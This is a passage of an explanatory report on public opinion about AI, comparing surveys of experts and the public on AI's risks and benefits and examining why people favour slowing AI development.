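Poll results have been fairly steady, which is some evidence that people aren't inventing their answers on the spot. Pew's share of concerned Americans has hardly moved since August 2023, and Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life went from 55% in March 2026 to 53% in September, through a summer of worrying news. But a steady total can hide a lot of movement. If 52 of 100 people are concerned, and over the next year ten of them relax while ten others become worried, the total is still 52, although a fifth of the group has changed sides. Only repeated interviews with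 the same people would show how often this happens.

Americans are using AI more despite their worries about it. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% among all adults. In an Ipsos poll cited in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of Americans said AI products make them nervous, and the same share said they expect to use AI more.

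People can sensibly use AI while wanting the government to restrain the companies that make it, just as drivers can support stricter limits on exhaust fumes. An accountant who stops using AI won't slow its development, and may lose clients to one who still uses it. Continuing to use AI is therefore not proof that someone is a hypocrite or that their worry is shallow.

Voting would be a better test, but voters have no clear way to express a wish to slow AI down. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public it has the right approach. Until one of them tries, election results won't show how much the wish to slow AI down affects votes.

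## Where researchers and the public differ

AI researchers and the public name mostly the same harms from AI. But most researchers expect AI to do a lot of good as well as some damage, while much of the public expects little good from it.

In a 2026 forecasting panel, members of the public were less hopeful than experts about AI's benefits, but they also thought a major AI-caused disaster was much less likely than experts did.

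### The same harms, but fewer benefits

O'Donovan and colleagues reused several questions from polls of the British public in their London survey of AI researchers. Some came from an Office for National Statistics survey of adults in Great Britain (ONS, 2023), which ran from 26 July to 1 October 2023. The AI researchers answered about a year later, in June and July 2024.

| Opinion | AI researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
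|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Benefits outweigh or equal the risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI could not have a positive impact | Under 1% | 36% |

Researchers and the public most often chose the same three harms from a list of possible harms: fake news and disinformation (68% of the public), the use of personal data without consent (72%), and cybercrime (60%). The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was fewer social interactions.

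A ready-made list makes agreement more likely, because people can select data use even if they have never thought about it. But the researchers had named misuse and misinformation among their greatest worries in open-ended answers, so the list didn't create that concern. Two groups can also rank harms in the same order and still disagree about how bad each would be.

Comparing a worldwide sample with a national one is risky. The researchers worked in 92 countries, and only 11% of those who named a country were in the United Kingdom. O’Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest on any major issue, so location probably doesn't explain the gap. The year between the surveys could matter, though British opinion was fairly stable in the short run. In a second ONS (2023) survey that November, 26% saw more risks than benefits.

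Another 16% of the public didn't know whether the risks or the benefits were greater. Leaving them out raises the share who thought the risks were greater to a third, which widens the gap.

The difference between 36% and under 1% is less reliable because ONS asked how AI could have a positive impact on "your life", while the London survey asked about "people's lives". A retired person without a computer may expect no personal benefit from AI but still think it will help doctors. Among Britons aged 70 and over, 57% saw no possible benefit to their own lives, and some of those who explained their answer mentioned being retired or not using computers. The question about whether risks outweigh benefits was about AI in general, so it is the better comparison.

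### Two American surveys with the same questions

The best direct comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States from 14 August to 31 October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of which covered business, policy or ethics, so the group includes more than just people who build AI systems.

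| Opinion | Public | Experts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% | 52 |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
| AI will be good for the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% | 39 |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% | 36 |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% | 36 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% | 31 |
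| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Researchers and the public differ most about AI's benefits. They hardly differ on two of the four specific harms, but the public worries much more about losing jobs and about people growing apart. The public is also more likely to expect personal harm from AI (43%, against 15% of researchers).

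The public is more pessimistic than experts about jobs overall, but not about every occupation. Overall, 64% of adults and 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers. The experts' answers are consistent if they think AI will create other work to offset these losses, which many of the public may doubt.

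Experts' optimism did not extend to elections or news. Only about one in ten experts and one in ten members of the public thought AI would be good for elections, and few in either group thought it would be good for news.

The two groups largely agree about regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Similar shares, 55% of adults and 57% of experts, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

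British data show similar agreement about one specific rule. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers thought AI companies should need creators' explicit permission before training on their text or images. In a 2023 poll, 37% of the British public agreed, but a quarter answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people with an opinion, about half of both the public and the university researchers wanted explicit permission.

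### People who expect both harm and good

Asking whether someone is more excited or more concerned hides people who feel strongly both ways. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists’ and lay publics’ views of AI’s social impacts*, avoided this by measuring perceived risks and perceived benefits separately. They then used a statistical method called latent profile analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. Their survey of 2,352 AI scientists and a separate survey of the public gave these results, which O’Donovan and colleagues report:

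| Group | Risks they see | Benefits they see | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists and the public disagreed more about AI's benefits than about its risks. About 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks, but 62% of the scientists and only 26% of the public saw high benefits. Among those who saw high risks, about four in five scientists also saw high benefits, compared with fewer than half of the public.

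The most common view among scientists was that AI is both very dangerous and very useful. Only a fifth saw high benefits with low risks, so it is hard to describe scientists as complacent.

The scientists answered in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, so the size of each group may have changed since. The groups also depend on where the statistical method sets the boundaries between them, and a scientist near a boundary could easily have been placed in another group. The pattern still matches the British and Pew results, even though the three comparisons defined experts differently and asked different questions.

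### More worry with lower estimates of disaster

In two rounds of its monthly panel between April and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected opinions about AI's overall effect and then forecasts of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage):

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
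| Median estimate of the chance of a major harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |

The most hopeful group gave the highest chance of a disaster, and the least hopeful group gave the lowest. These answers are compatible because a technology that causes a disaster killing 50 people could still do far more good than harm, as aviation has.

The public's estimate may be lower partly because the public expects slower progress. The panel forecast when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. People who expect AI to improve slowly have reason to expect fewer disasters and fewer benefits from it.

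Another round of forecasts fits this explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel estimated deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The median expert expected 1.65 million if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but predicted a smaller difference between the two scenarios.

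Arithmetic may also explain some of the difference. A 4% chance of a disaster each year means a 62% chance of at least one over 24 years. Superforecasters have practice with this kind of calculation. Someone without it may judge a disaster unlikely in any given year and enter a low number for the whole period.

Much of what worries the public would also not count as a major harm event. Eileen Yam of Pew told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that when Americans described AI's main risks in their own words, many wrote about the erosion of human abilities. One teacher feared that children would stop developing curiosity and problem-solving skills. A whole generation could fail to develop them without 50 people dying, and the loss would be hard to measure in dollars.

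People can also expect the same harm but worry about it to different degrees. In the 2026 panel, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In Pew's 2024 surveys, the public was much more likely than experts to be highly concerned about a loss of human connection. The samples and questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But experts may expect the same loss as the public and think AI's benefits will outweigh it. A British respondent who saw no benefit in AI told ONS that dealing with it "makes me feel unimportant and lonely", and might not think better medicine would make up for that.

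### What could explain the gap

The evidence at most partly supports the view, held by many researchers, that the public worries because it doesn't understand AI. In the ONS survey, 43% of adults without a degree saw no possible benefit from AI to their own lives, compared with 20% of those with one. People who saw no benefit often said they didn't know enough about AI to think of any. But different groups of the population gave much the same answers about harms, and there was little sign that more educated people named different dangers.

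Education may also be a proxy for age, since older people are less likely to have a degree. In the forecasting panel, the experts gave a major disaster a higher chance than the public did, which counts against the idea that more knowledge would calm the public. If people learned what the experts know and came to share their views, they would become more hopeful about AI but also think a disaster more likely.

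Critics of the industry argue instead that researchers are optimistic because their salaries depend on AI. But money from AI companies can't explain most of the gap in the London survey, because 77% of the researchers surveyed worked at universities and research organisations. Even if every researcher who thought the risks outweighed the benefits worked at one of these institutions, they would make up only about 12% of the researchers there, still far below the 28% of the public who held that view.

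University researchers have their own stake in AI, including grants, careers and the belief that their work matters. Superforecasters are a better test of whether optimism about AI depends on working in the field, because they usually don't specialise in it. They were even more hopeful than the panel's experts, so working in the field can't be necessary for optimism, although it may make people more optimistic.

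Working in industry seems to affect some opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts in private companies had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at colleges and universities. The surveys don't show why. People in industry may have seen how much care their colleagues take, or they may not like to think badly of their employers.

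Experts and the public trust AI companies about equally little, so trust doesn't explain the gap between their views. In the Pew surveys, 59% of adults and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That four-point gap is far too small to account for the 39-point gap in whether they expect AI to be good for the country. Distrust could still matter more to the public if people with no say in what companies build feel more exposed to the companies' mistakes.

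Trust in AI itself differs much more. According to Wiblin's summary of Pew's findings, 51% of experts would trust AI to make important decisions, compared with 13% of the public. This may only restate the gap between the two groups, though, since people who trust a technology with important decisions will expect more good from it.

People may also distrust the scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a national probability panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 and found that the public viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because people believed that AI science causes unintended consequences. Many AI scientists may well share this belief, since half of those in Bao, Calice and Brossard's survey saw high risks.

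A more promising explanation is that researchers expect to gain more from AI than the public does. The widest gap in Pew's comparison was in expected personal benefit. In Britain, 51% of people in professional jobs thought AI would benefit them, compared with 32% of all adults. Professionals were also more likely than most workers to think AI could make their job easier (41%), although a third thought it could put their job at risk. An AI researcher will probably find uses for a better AI system as soon as it is released, while a secretary may reasonably worry about losing their job to it.

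Expecting to gain from AI is hard to distinguish from being optimistic about it in general, because someone who thinks AI will benefit everyone will also expect to benefit personally. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare experts and members of the public who expect the same personal gain, and see whether they still disagree about AI's effect on the country. They can't do this with the published averages.

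A sense of control might also matter. Yam told Wiblin that people chose to use the internet, whereas AI reaches them whether they want it or not. In 1999, when about 40% of Americans were online, a poll found that 62% liked having access to so much information. AI is also harder to notice. A third of British adults said they could hardly ever or never tell when they were using it.

Pew's surveys give this explanation some support. About six in ten adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, and a smaller share of experts said the same. Experts were as likely as the public to want more control, but people can want more control when they already have some. An expert who dislikes a product can often switch it off, choose another or explain to an employer why it doesn't work, while a worker whose manager has installed it may not have those choices. The overall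 percentages don't show whether the people who feel they lack control are also the ones who expect little good from AI.

Some of the gap arises because most of Pew's experts were men, who were much more hopeful than the female experts. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still about three times the public's 17%. Female experts were also three times as likely to be hopeful as women in general (36% against 12%), so gender explains only part of the gap.

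Willingness to answer could have a much larger effect. Pew Research Center warns that its expert results represent only the experts who responded, and people who find AI exciting may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The forecasting panel gives a rough idea of how much this might matter for the public. Its public members were mostly people who had been especially active in earlier studies, weighted to resemble the country.

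Among members of the public in the panel, 42.0% expected AI to be good for the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's randomly recruited sample. The experts' answers were almost identical, at 57.5% in the panel and 56% in Pew's survey. The gap between experts and the public was about 16 points in the panel and 39 in Pew's surveys.

The surveys' results probably differ because people who enjoy making forecasts every month are more interested in technology, and more comfortable with it, than most Americans. This self-selection may not be the whole reason, since the surveys were nearly two years apart and may have offered different answer options. A general improvement in opinion is unlikely to be the reason, since other polls became more negative over that period.

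The panel's 35% figure for the public's estimate of disaster comes from people who are unusually hopeful about AI for members of the public, so a more typical sample might give a higher or lower figure. The panel's results don't show which, because its most hopeful group, the superforecasters, also gave the highest chance of disaster.

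## Does opposition follow from estimates of risk?

In surveys, people who see more risk in AI are much more likely to favour slowing it down. This gives some support to the simplest explanation for why people want AI developed more slowly, which is that they think rapid development is dangerous. But the public rates a major AI disaster as less likely than experts do, so high risk estimates can't be the whole explanation. People may also expect too little good from AI to want it quickly, or they may dislike AI for some other reason and judge it dangerous as a result.

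### Three accounts of how people judge risk

Legal scholars and psychologists argued about the same problem twenty years ago, over nuclear power, guns and climate change. In the 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein blamed many public fears on faulty reasoning and wanted expert agencies, shielded from political pressure, to regulate risks. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied that many of these fears express people's values.

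Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, later set out three accounts of how people judge risk:

- People weigh risks rationally. They compare the likely harms of an activity with its likely benefits, and fear is just a by-product of the result.
- People weigh risks with bias. They lack the time and information for a proper comparison, so they rely on their feelings, which make vivid dangers seem more likely than they are.
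- People judge risks by their values. They respond to what it would mean for their way of life if society treated the activity as dangerous, and their emotions help them see which answer fits.

Suppose a man wants to keep AI from deciding court cases. If he weighs risks rationally, he has compared the mistakes of AI judges with those of human ones. If he is biased, he may be unable to forget one terrible case he read about. If he judges by his values, he thinks a defendant deserves to face a human being, and AI's mistakes seem more dangerous to him for that reason. He would give a pollster the same answer whichever way he reached his view.

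The difference between bias and values matters for policy, because officials might reasonably try to correct a bias but have less excuse for overruling people's values. Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that cultural differences in fear result from limited reasoning, partly because people influence one another's beliefs. On this view, an official who ignores a mistake about facts isn't ignoring anyone's values. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, still thought it undemocratic simply to dismiss popular fears, and pointed out that values affect experts' assessments too.

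Kahan's group spent the next decade testing whether careless thinking causes these disputes. Kahan's *Key Insight* (2016) reports that the people most inclined to careful, effortful reasoning were also the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. That is good evidence that a lack of thought doesn't cause the disputes. It doesn't show that either side is right, since a skilled reasoner may be better at defending a mistake. Americans were also already divided along political lines on these issues, but hardly so on AI by 2025, when nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans rated its risk to society as high.

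### A rule that keeps the explanations apart

A simple rule helps to separate the possible reasons for wanting AI slowed down. Suppose a person favours slowing whenever

w × (p × H) + V > B

where:

- p is the extra chance of harm from developing AI fast instead of slowly.
- H is the size of that harm.
- w is the weight the person gives to possible losses, which depends on temperament.
- V is any objection that doesn't depend on outcomes, which comes from the person's values.
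- B is the benefit the person would give up by going slowly.

H, V and B are all in the same units, whatever the person uses to compare good and bad outcomes. Take p = 4%, H = 100 and B = 5. Someone who gives possible losses no extra weight (w = 1) and has no other objection (V = 0) gets 4 on the left side. That is less than 5, so this person doesn't favour slowing. Changing any one of the numbers can reverse the answer:

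| What changes | Left side | B | Favours slowing? | Extra chance of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 5 | No | 5% |
| Higher risk estimate (p = 6%) | 6 | 5 | Yes | 5% |
| More cautious temperament (w = 2) | 8 | 5 | Yes | 2.5% |
| Objection from values (V = 2) | 6 | 5 | Yes | 3% |
| Lower expected benefit (B = 3) | 4 | 3 | Yes | 3% |

Each person favours slowing AI when p is above the value in the last column, which is (B − V) ÷ (w × H). Four of these five people would tell a pollster they want AI slowed down, and three of those four have the same risk estimate as the person who doesn't.

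An objection of V = 2 is enough to make this person favour slowing, but only when added to the extra risk of fast development. Without that risk, they would have 2 on the left and 5 on the right, and wouldn't favour slowing. Someone would favour slowing regardless of the risk only if their objection were larger than 5.

p is the *extra* chance of harm from developing AI faster. Someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe at any speed has a p of zero, and so no reason based on risk to slow it down. Someone who expects a slowdown to let a more careless country take the lead might have a negative p. Pollsters usually ask how dangerous AI is, not how much of the danger comes from its speed. The forecasting panel's separate estimates for slow and rapid progress come closer to measuring p, although its two scenarios may differ in more than speed.

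Values also affect H and B. A parent who thinks it terrible for children to lose the ability to write will give that harm a larger H than a parent who sees writing as a chore. Someone who doesn't care about cheaper software will give a small B to an AI boom that brings it. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how serious its risks are. Even a perfect match between risk ratings and support for slowing AI could partly reflect differences in values.

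### From perceived risk to support for slowing

The argument that people want AI slowed because of their risk estimates has four premises:

1. People think AI is likely to do serious harm.
2. They think slower development would prevent some of that harm.
3. They think this would be worth the benefits they'd give up.
4. They favour slowing because they hold these beliefs.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how the public sees AI risks and on the link between risk and policy. It uses a May to July 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, recruited from online panels to match the census. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about risk from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. The average was 5.07 for the statement that AI may harm future generations, 4.94 for harm to people in the United States, 4.39 for harm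 to the respondent personally, and 3.86 for the statement that AI is "likely to cause human extinction".

On average, people leaned towards expecting harm, though not extinction. But someone can think AI "may be harmful" without thinking the risk is high, so the averages are clearer evidence of widespread unease than of high risk estimates.

The same people rated three statements about slowing AI down, such as support for government regulation that does so. Another three were about bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. Average support was 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for bans. Bullock and colleagues then checked how much of the variation in support they could explain as they added more information about each person:

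| Information about each person | Slowing | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, politics and exposure to AI | 8% | 6% |
| The same, plus trust in government, AI companies and AI systems | 28% | 20% |
| The same, plus perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing and bans. Among people who were alike on everything else in the table, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing (about 0.8 points) and 0.59 higher on support for bans (about 1 point).

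These are large effects for survey research, but the true effect of risk estimates could be smaller. Bullock and colleagues did not measure how much good people expected from AI. If people who see high risks also see few benefits, low expected benefit explains some of the apparent effect of risk.

Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey. They would score high on both risk and bans, because agreeing with those statements always raised the score. The questions about slowing included one statement against regulation, which partly corrects for this habit and might be why risk scores predicted support for slowing less well than support for bans. People did agree with the statement for regulation slightly more firmly than they disagreed with the one against it.

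The survey provides less evidence on whether people think a slowdown would work, because respondents weren't asked whether it would make AI safer. Someone could think AI is dangerous but a slowdown is pointless because other countries would carry on. Among people with similar views on risk, those who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing and bans. For slowing, this link was twice as strong when the measure of trust included whether governments have the power to regulate AI. This may be because people are more willing to back a slowdown when they think someone could enforce it.

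Support for slowing AI was lower among people with more trust in AI companies and higher among people with more trust in government. This may help explain why *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that distrust of institutions didn't necessarily predict opposition to AI development. Someone who distrusts both companies and governments may want AI slowed but not want to give officials the power to do it.

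### How much benefits matter

People's expectations of benefit seem to shape their view of AI even more than the risks they see. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote 71 short descriptions of what AI might do within ten years. They asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 15 each for likelihood, risk to themselves, usefulness and overall value, meaning how positive or negative they found it. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from −100 to +100:

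| Description | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |
| AI drives cars by itself | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| AI creates valuable works of art | 15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| AI writes news by itself | 56 | 50 | −4 | −23 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |

People rated AI art among the safest of the 71 descriptions, but they still disliked the idea because they saw no use for it. They thought self-driving cars were fairly risky but useful enough to be slightly positive overall. Across all the descriptions, ratings of risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the variation in value ratings, and benefit carried more weight (0.67, against 0.49 for risk).

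The 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to many people and averaging hundreds of answers removes most of the disagreement between individuals. Brauner and colleagues asked whether people liked each outcome, but did not ask whether they wanted AI developed more slowly.

How likely people thought an AI development was had almost no connection with how they valued it. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) concludes that people judge whether a development is desirable independently of whether they expect it to happen. That result is expected given the questions, and it doesn't mean people ignore probability when they decide what to do. A house fire is just as bad when it is unlikely, but a homeowner deciding how much to spend on insurance still considers the odds.

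The risk scores are also hard to interpret. People rated AI that writes the news as riskier than AI that destroys humanity, perhaps because they thought the second was unlikely. If so, their risk scores already include some judgment of probability.

Philipp Brauner told Dolan that showing people concrete benefits might increase acceptance of AI more than reducing its risks would, but he called this controversial because the dangers are real. Comparing descriptions can't show what would happen if companies advertised AI's benefits more, and advertising wouldn't make anyone safer. The result fits the earlier finding that researchers and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its risks. Under the rule, a person can come to favour slowing because B falls from 5 to 3, without becoming more afraid.

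Risk and benefit together don't account for everything people object to. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 American adults about 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each person saw 12 of them, ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability) and rated their acceptability from 1 to 7. The five qualities predicted 91.4% of the differences in average acceptability between applications, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone.

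For example, people found it much less acceptable for a company to feed an AI system false data so that it gives biased results than for a person to overload their own AI with impossible requests to try to break it (1.50, against 3.16). Yet the company's action looks better on risk and benefit combined. Slightly more people called it risky (57%, against 49%), but far more thought it would benefit someone (45%, against 7%). A likely reason people found it less acceptable is that 95% called it dishonest, compared with 36% for the person's action.

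Objections that a practice is dishonest or unnatural seem to be the kind V represents, though some people may call a practice dishonest partly because they expect it to hurt someone.

The five qualities account for 91.4% of the variation between applications, but they explain much less about why people disagree with one another. Only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between applications, so the five qualities account for roughly a third of all the variation. Nearly everyone thinks it is unacceptable for AI to make decisions about launching nuclear weapons and fine to thank a chatbot, but knowing why people agree on these cases doesn't do much to explain why only some of them want AI slowed down.

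Brauner and colleagues compared people as well as descriptions. People who saw more benefit in AI tended to view it more positively overall (a correlation of 0.87), and those who saw more risk tended to view it more negatively (between −0.71 and −0.75). Perceived benefit therefore seems to matter at least as much as perceived risk in explaining why people's views of AI differ. Finding out whether the same is true of support for slowing AI would require a survey that measures perceived benefit, perceived risk and support for slowing.

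### Whether dislike produces the estimate

The main objection to the argument from risk estimates is that people may dislike AI first and judge it dangerous as a result. Psychologists call this kind of shortcut the affect heuristic, in which people use their overall feeling about something to answer harder questions about its risks and benefits.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) set out to explain why people who think something is risky usually also think it has little benefit. Risky things should actually tend to be useful, because societies usually ban whatever is both dangerous and useless. A general feeling of like or dislike would explain the pattern, since people who like something would rate its benefits higher and its risks lower.

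In a test of this idea, 54 psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and pesticides. About half the students had roughly five seconds per rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 for these hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 for the hurried students and close to zero for the others. The results are consistent with people relying on their feelings when they lack time to think, but the experiment was small and a second analysis gave a weaker result.

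Ratings of AI follow the same pattern. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, people who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64. If dislike of AI affects both ratings, it could also produce the strong link Bullock and colleagues found between perceived risk and support for slowing AI, even if risk estimates had no influence on anyone's policy views. Resentment of AI companies, for example, might lead someone to agree both that AI is dangerous and that the government should slow it down.

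People can also have strong feelings about a technology they know almost nothing about. In an experiment on nanotechnology that Kahan describes, about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about it, but close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Their feelings strongly influenced that opinion. The results fitted Kahan's prediction that feelings have more influence once people know more about the subject, so more information might not lead people to rely on calculation instead.

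But feelings can come from information about risk. In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information meant to change their overall impression of a technology, and their ratings of both risk and benefit changed. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Each person read that nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives had high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits.

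Most of the original result held up. People who read that the risks were high lowered their ratings of the benefits, but those who read that the benefits were low did not raise their ratings of the risks. If AI works the same way, people who see no use for it won't necessarily think it dangerous.

Efendic and colleagues warn that none of this proves feelings are responsible. An AI system that constantly makes mistakes is both more dangerous and less useful, so a person could infer one from the other without any emotion. Kahan adds that people's values could produce both ratings, and says that evidence of emotion shaping risk judgments fits his view as well as Sunstein's.

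The experiments also give some support to the argument from risk estimates, because reading something new about risks or benefits changed participants' minds. Someone who reads that AI agents broke into companies' computers may become frightened, come to dislike AI and then want it slowed down. Feelings play a part in this, but they are a response to news about a real danger. The objection is stronger if the dislike comes from elsewhere, such as resentment of rich technology executives or distaste for machine-made art.

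Eriksson and colleagues tried to remove the effect of dislike from their results. For each application, they split people by whether they found it acceptable, then averaged the two groups' views of its qualities. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the differences in acceptability, about half as much as before. Part of that drop may be noise, because only about 70 people rated each application, so some of the groups were very small.

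People who found an application acceptable and people who didn't still largely agreed about which applications were risky (their ratings correlated at 0.69). This suggests that people don't call applications risky mainly because they dislike them. They agreed much less about which were beneficial (0.20), so dislike may distort people's view of AI's benefits more than their view of its risks.

### What happens when estimates change

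A good way to test whether risk estimates cause people to favour slowing AI down would be to raise or lower those estimates for a random half of a group, then ask everyone whether they support a slowdown. People's estimates can change, and in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found a change in survey answers after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physics lecturer Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a conversation. The paper compares the answers of 89 people, about half the audience, who completed the survey both before and after the event.

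The mean estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people chose a higher range and six chose a lower one. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine chose a higher range and none chose a lower one. Two of the ten self-described experts chose a lower range and none chose a higher one.

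The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Estimates of risk moved in the same direction. But neither survey included a question about slowing AI down.

Agreement that the risk should be a priority also didn't depend much on having a high estimate. Before the event, 43% of respondents put the chance below 40%. Only 7% didn't agree, so most of those with lower estimates must have agreed.

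The survey has other weaknesses. It had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted. The audience was self-selected, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even when answering anonymously. Soares gave the talk and was also one of the paper's two authors.

The survey also had people assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their answers estimate the danger if development goes fast. To get p, someone would also have to ask how large the danger would be if development went slowly, and subtract that from the first estimate.

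Pollsters could learn more by giving people an estimate of the risk than by trying to change the one they have. They could ask whether a person would want AI slowed if rapid development added five percentage points to the chance of a disaster, then one point, then zero. The figure at which someone changes their answer is the "extra chance of harm needed" in the table above. Anyone who still wants AI slowed when the extra risk is zero has a reason other than risk.

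Kahan cites a similar question about guns. Among people who opposed stricter gun control, 87% agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. Some of them might have wavered if they had seen crime fall, since it is easy to tell a pollster that no evidence would change one's mind. Similarly, people who have worried about AI for years may find a risk-free version hard to imagine, and may answer the question about the AI they expect.

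## Does opposition rest on temperament?

Temperament explains little of the opposition to rapid AI development, although some people who want AI developed quickly think their opponents are simply anxious, pessimistic or afraid of change. Anxious people are slightly more likely than calm ones to support strict limits on AI, but in a survey of nearly 48,000 New Zealanders, personality explained less than 2% of the differences in support.

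Temperament means stable dispositions such as anxiety, optimism and dislike of risk. It differs from values, which concern what a person thinks is good or right. A cheerful, adventurous person can still think it wrong for a machine to sentence a criminal. Temperament also differs from a passing mood. Someone who sleeps badly for a week after reading about rogue AI agents isn't necessarily an anxious person.

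### Who makes the claim

The economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *AI fear is mostly fear of future* that "most people have always feared change". Hanson writes that people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. Hanson thinks this is why the public turned against nuclear energy fifty years ago and against the genetic engineering of humans more recently. ChatGPT gave people a similarly vivid look at a future full of AI. Hanson adds in Quillette's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that some people are probably just prejudiced against "a metal mind".

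Others make similar claims. The commentator daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, blames "negativity bias", a preference for bad news and dangerous ideas. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, wrote in a 2023 essay for the firm that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "moral panic". Fortune (2023) reports that he also compared worry about AI to "COVID hysteria" and the Salem witch trials.

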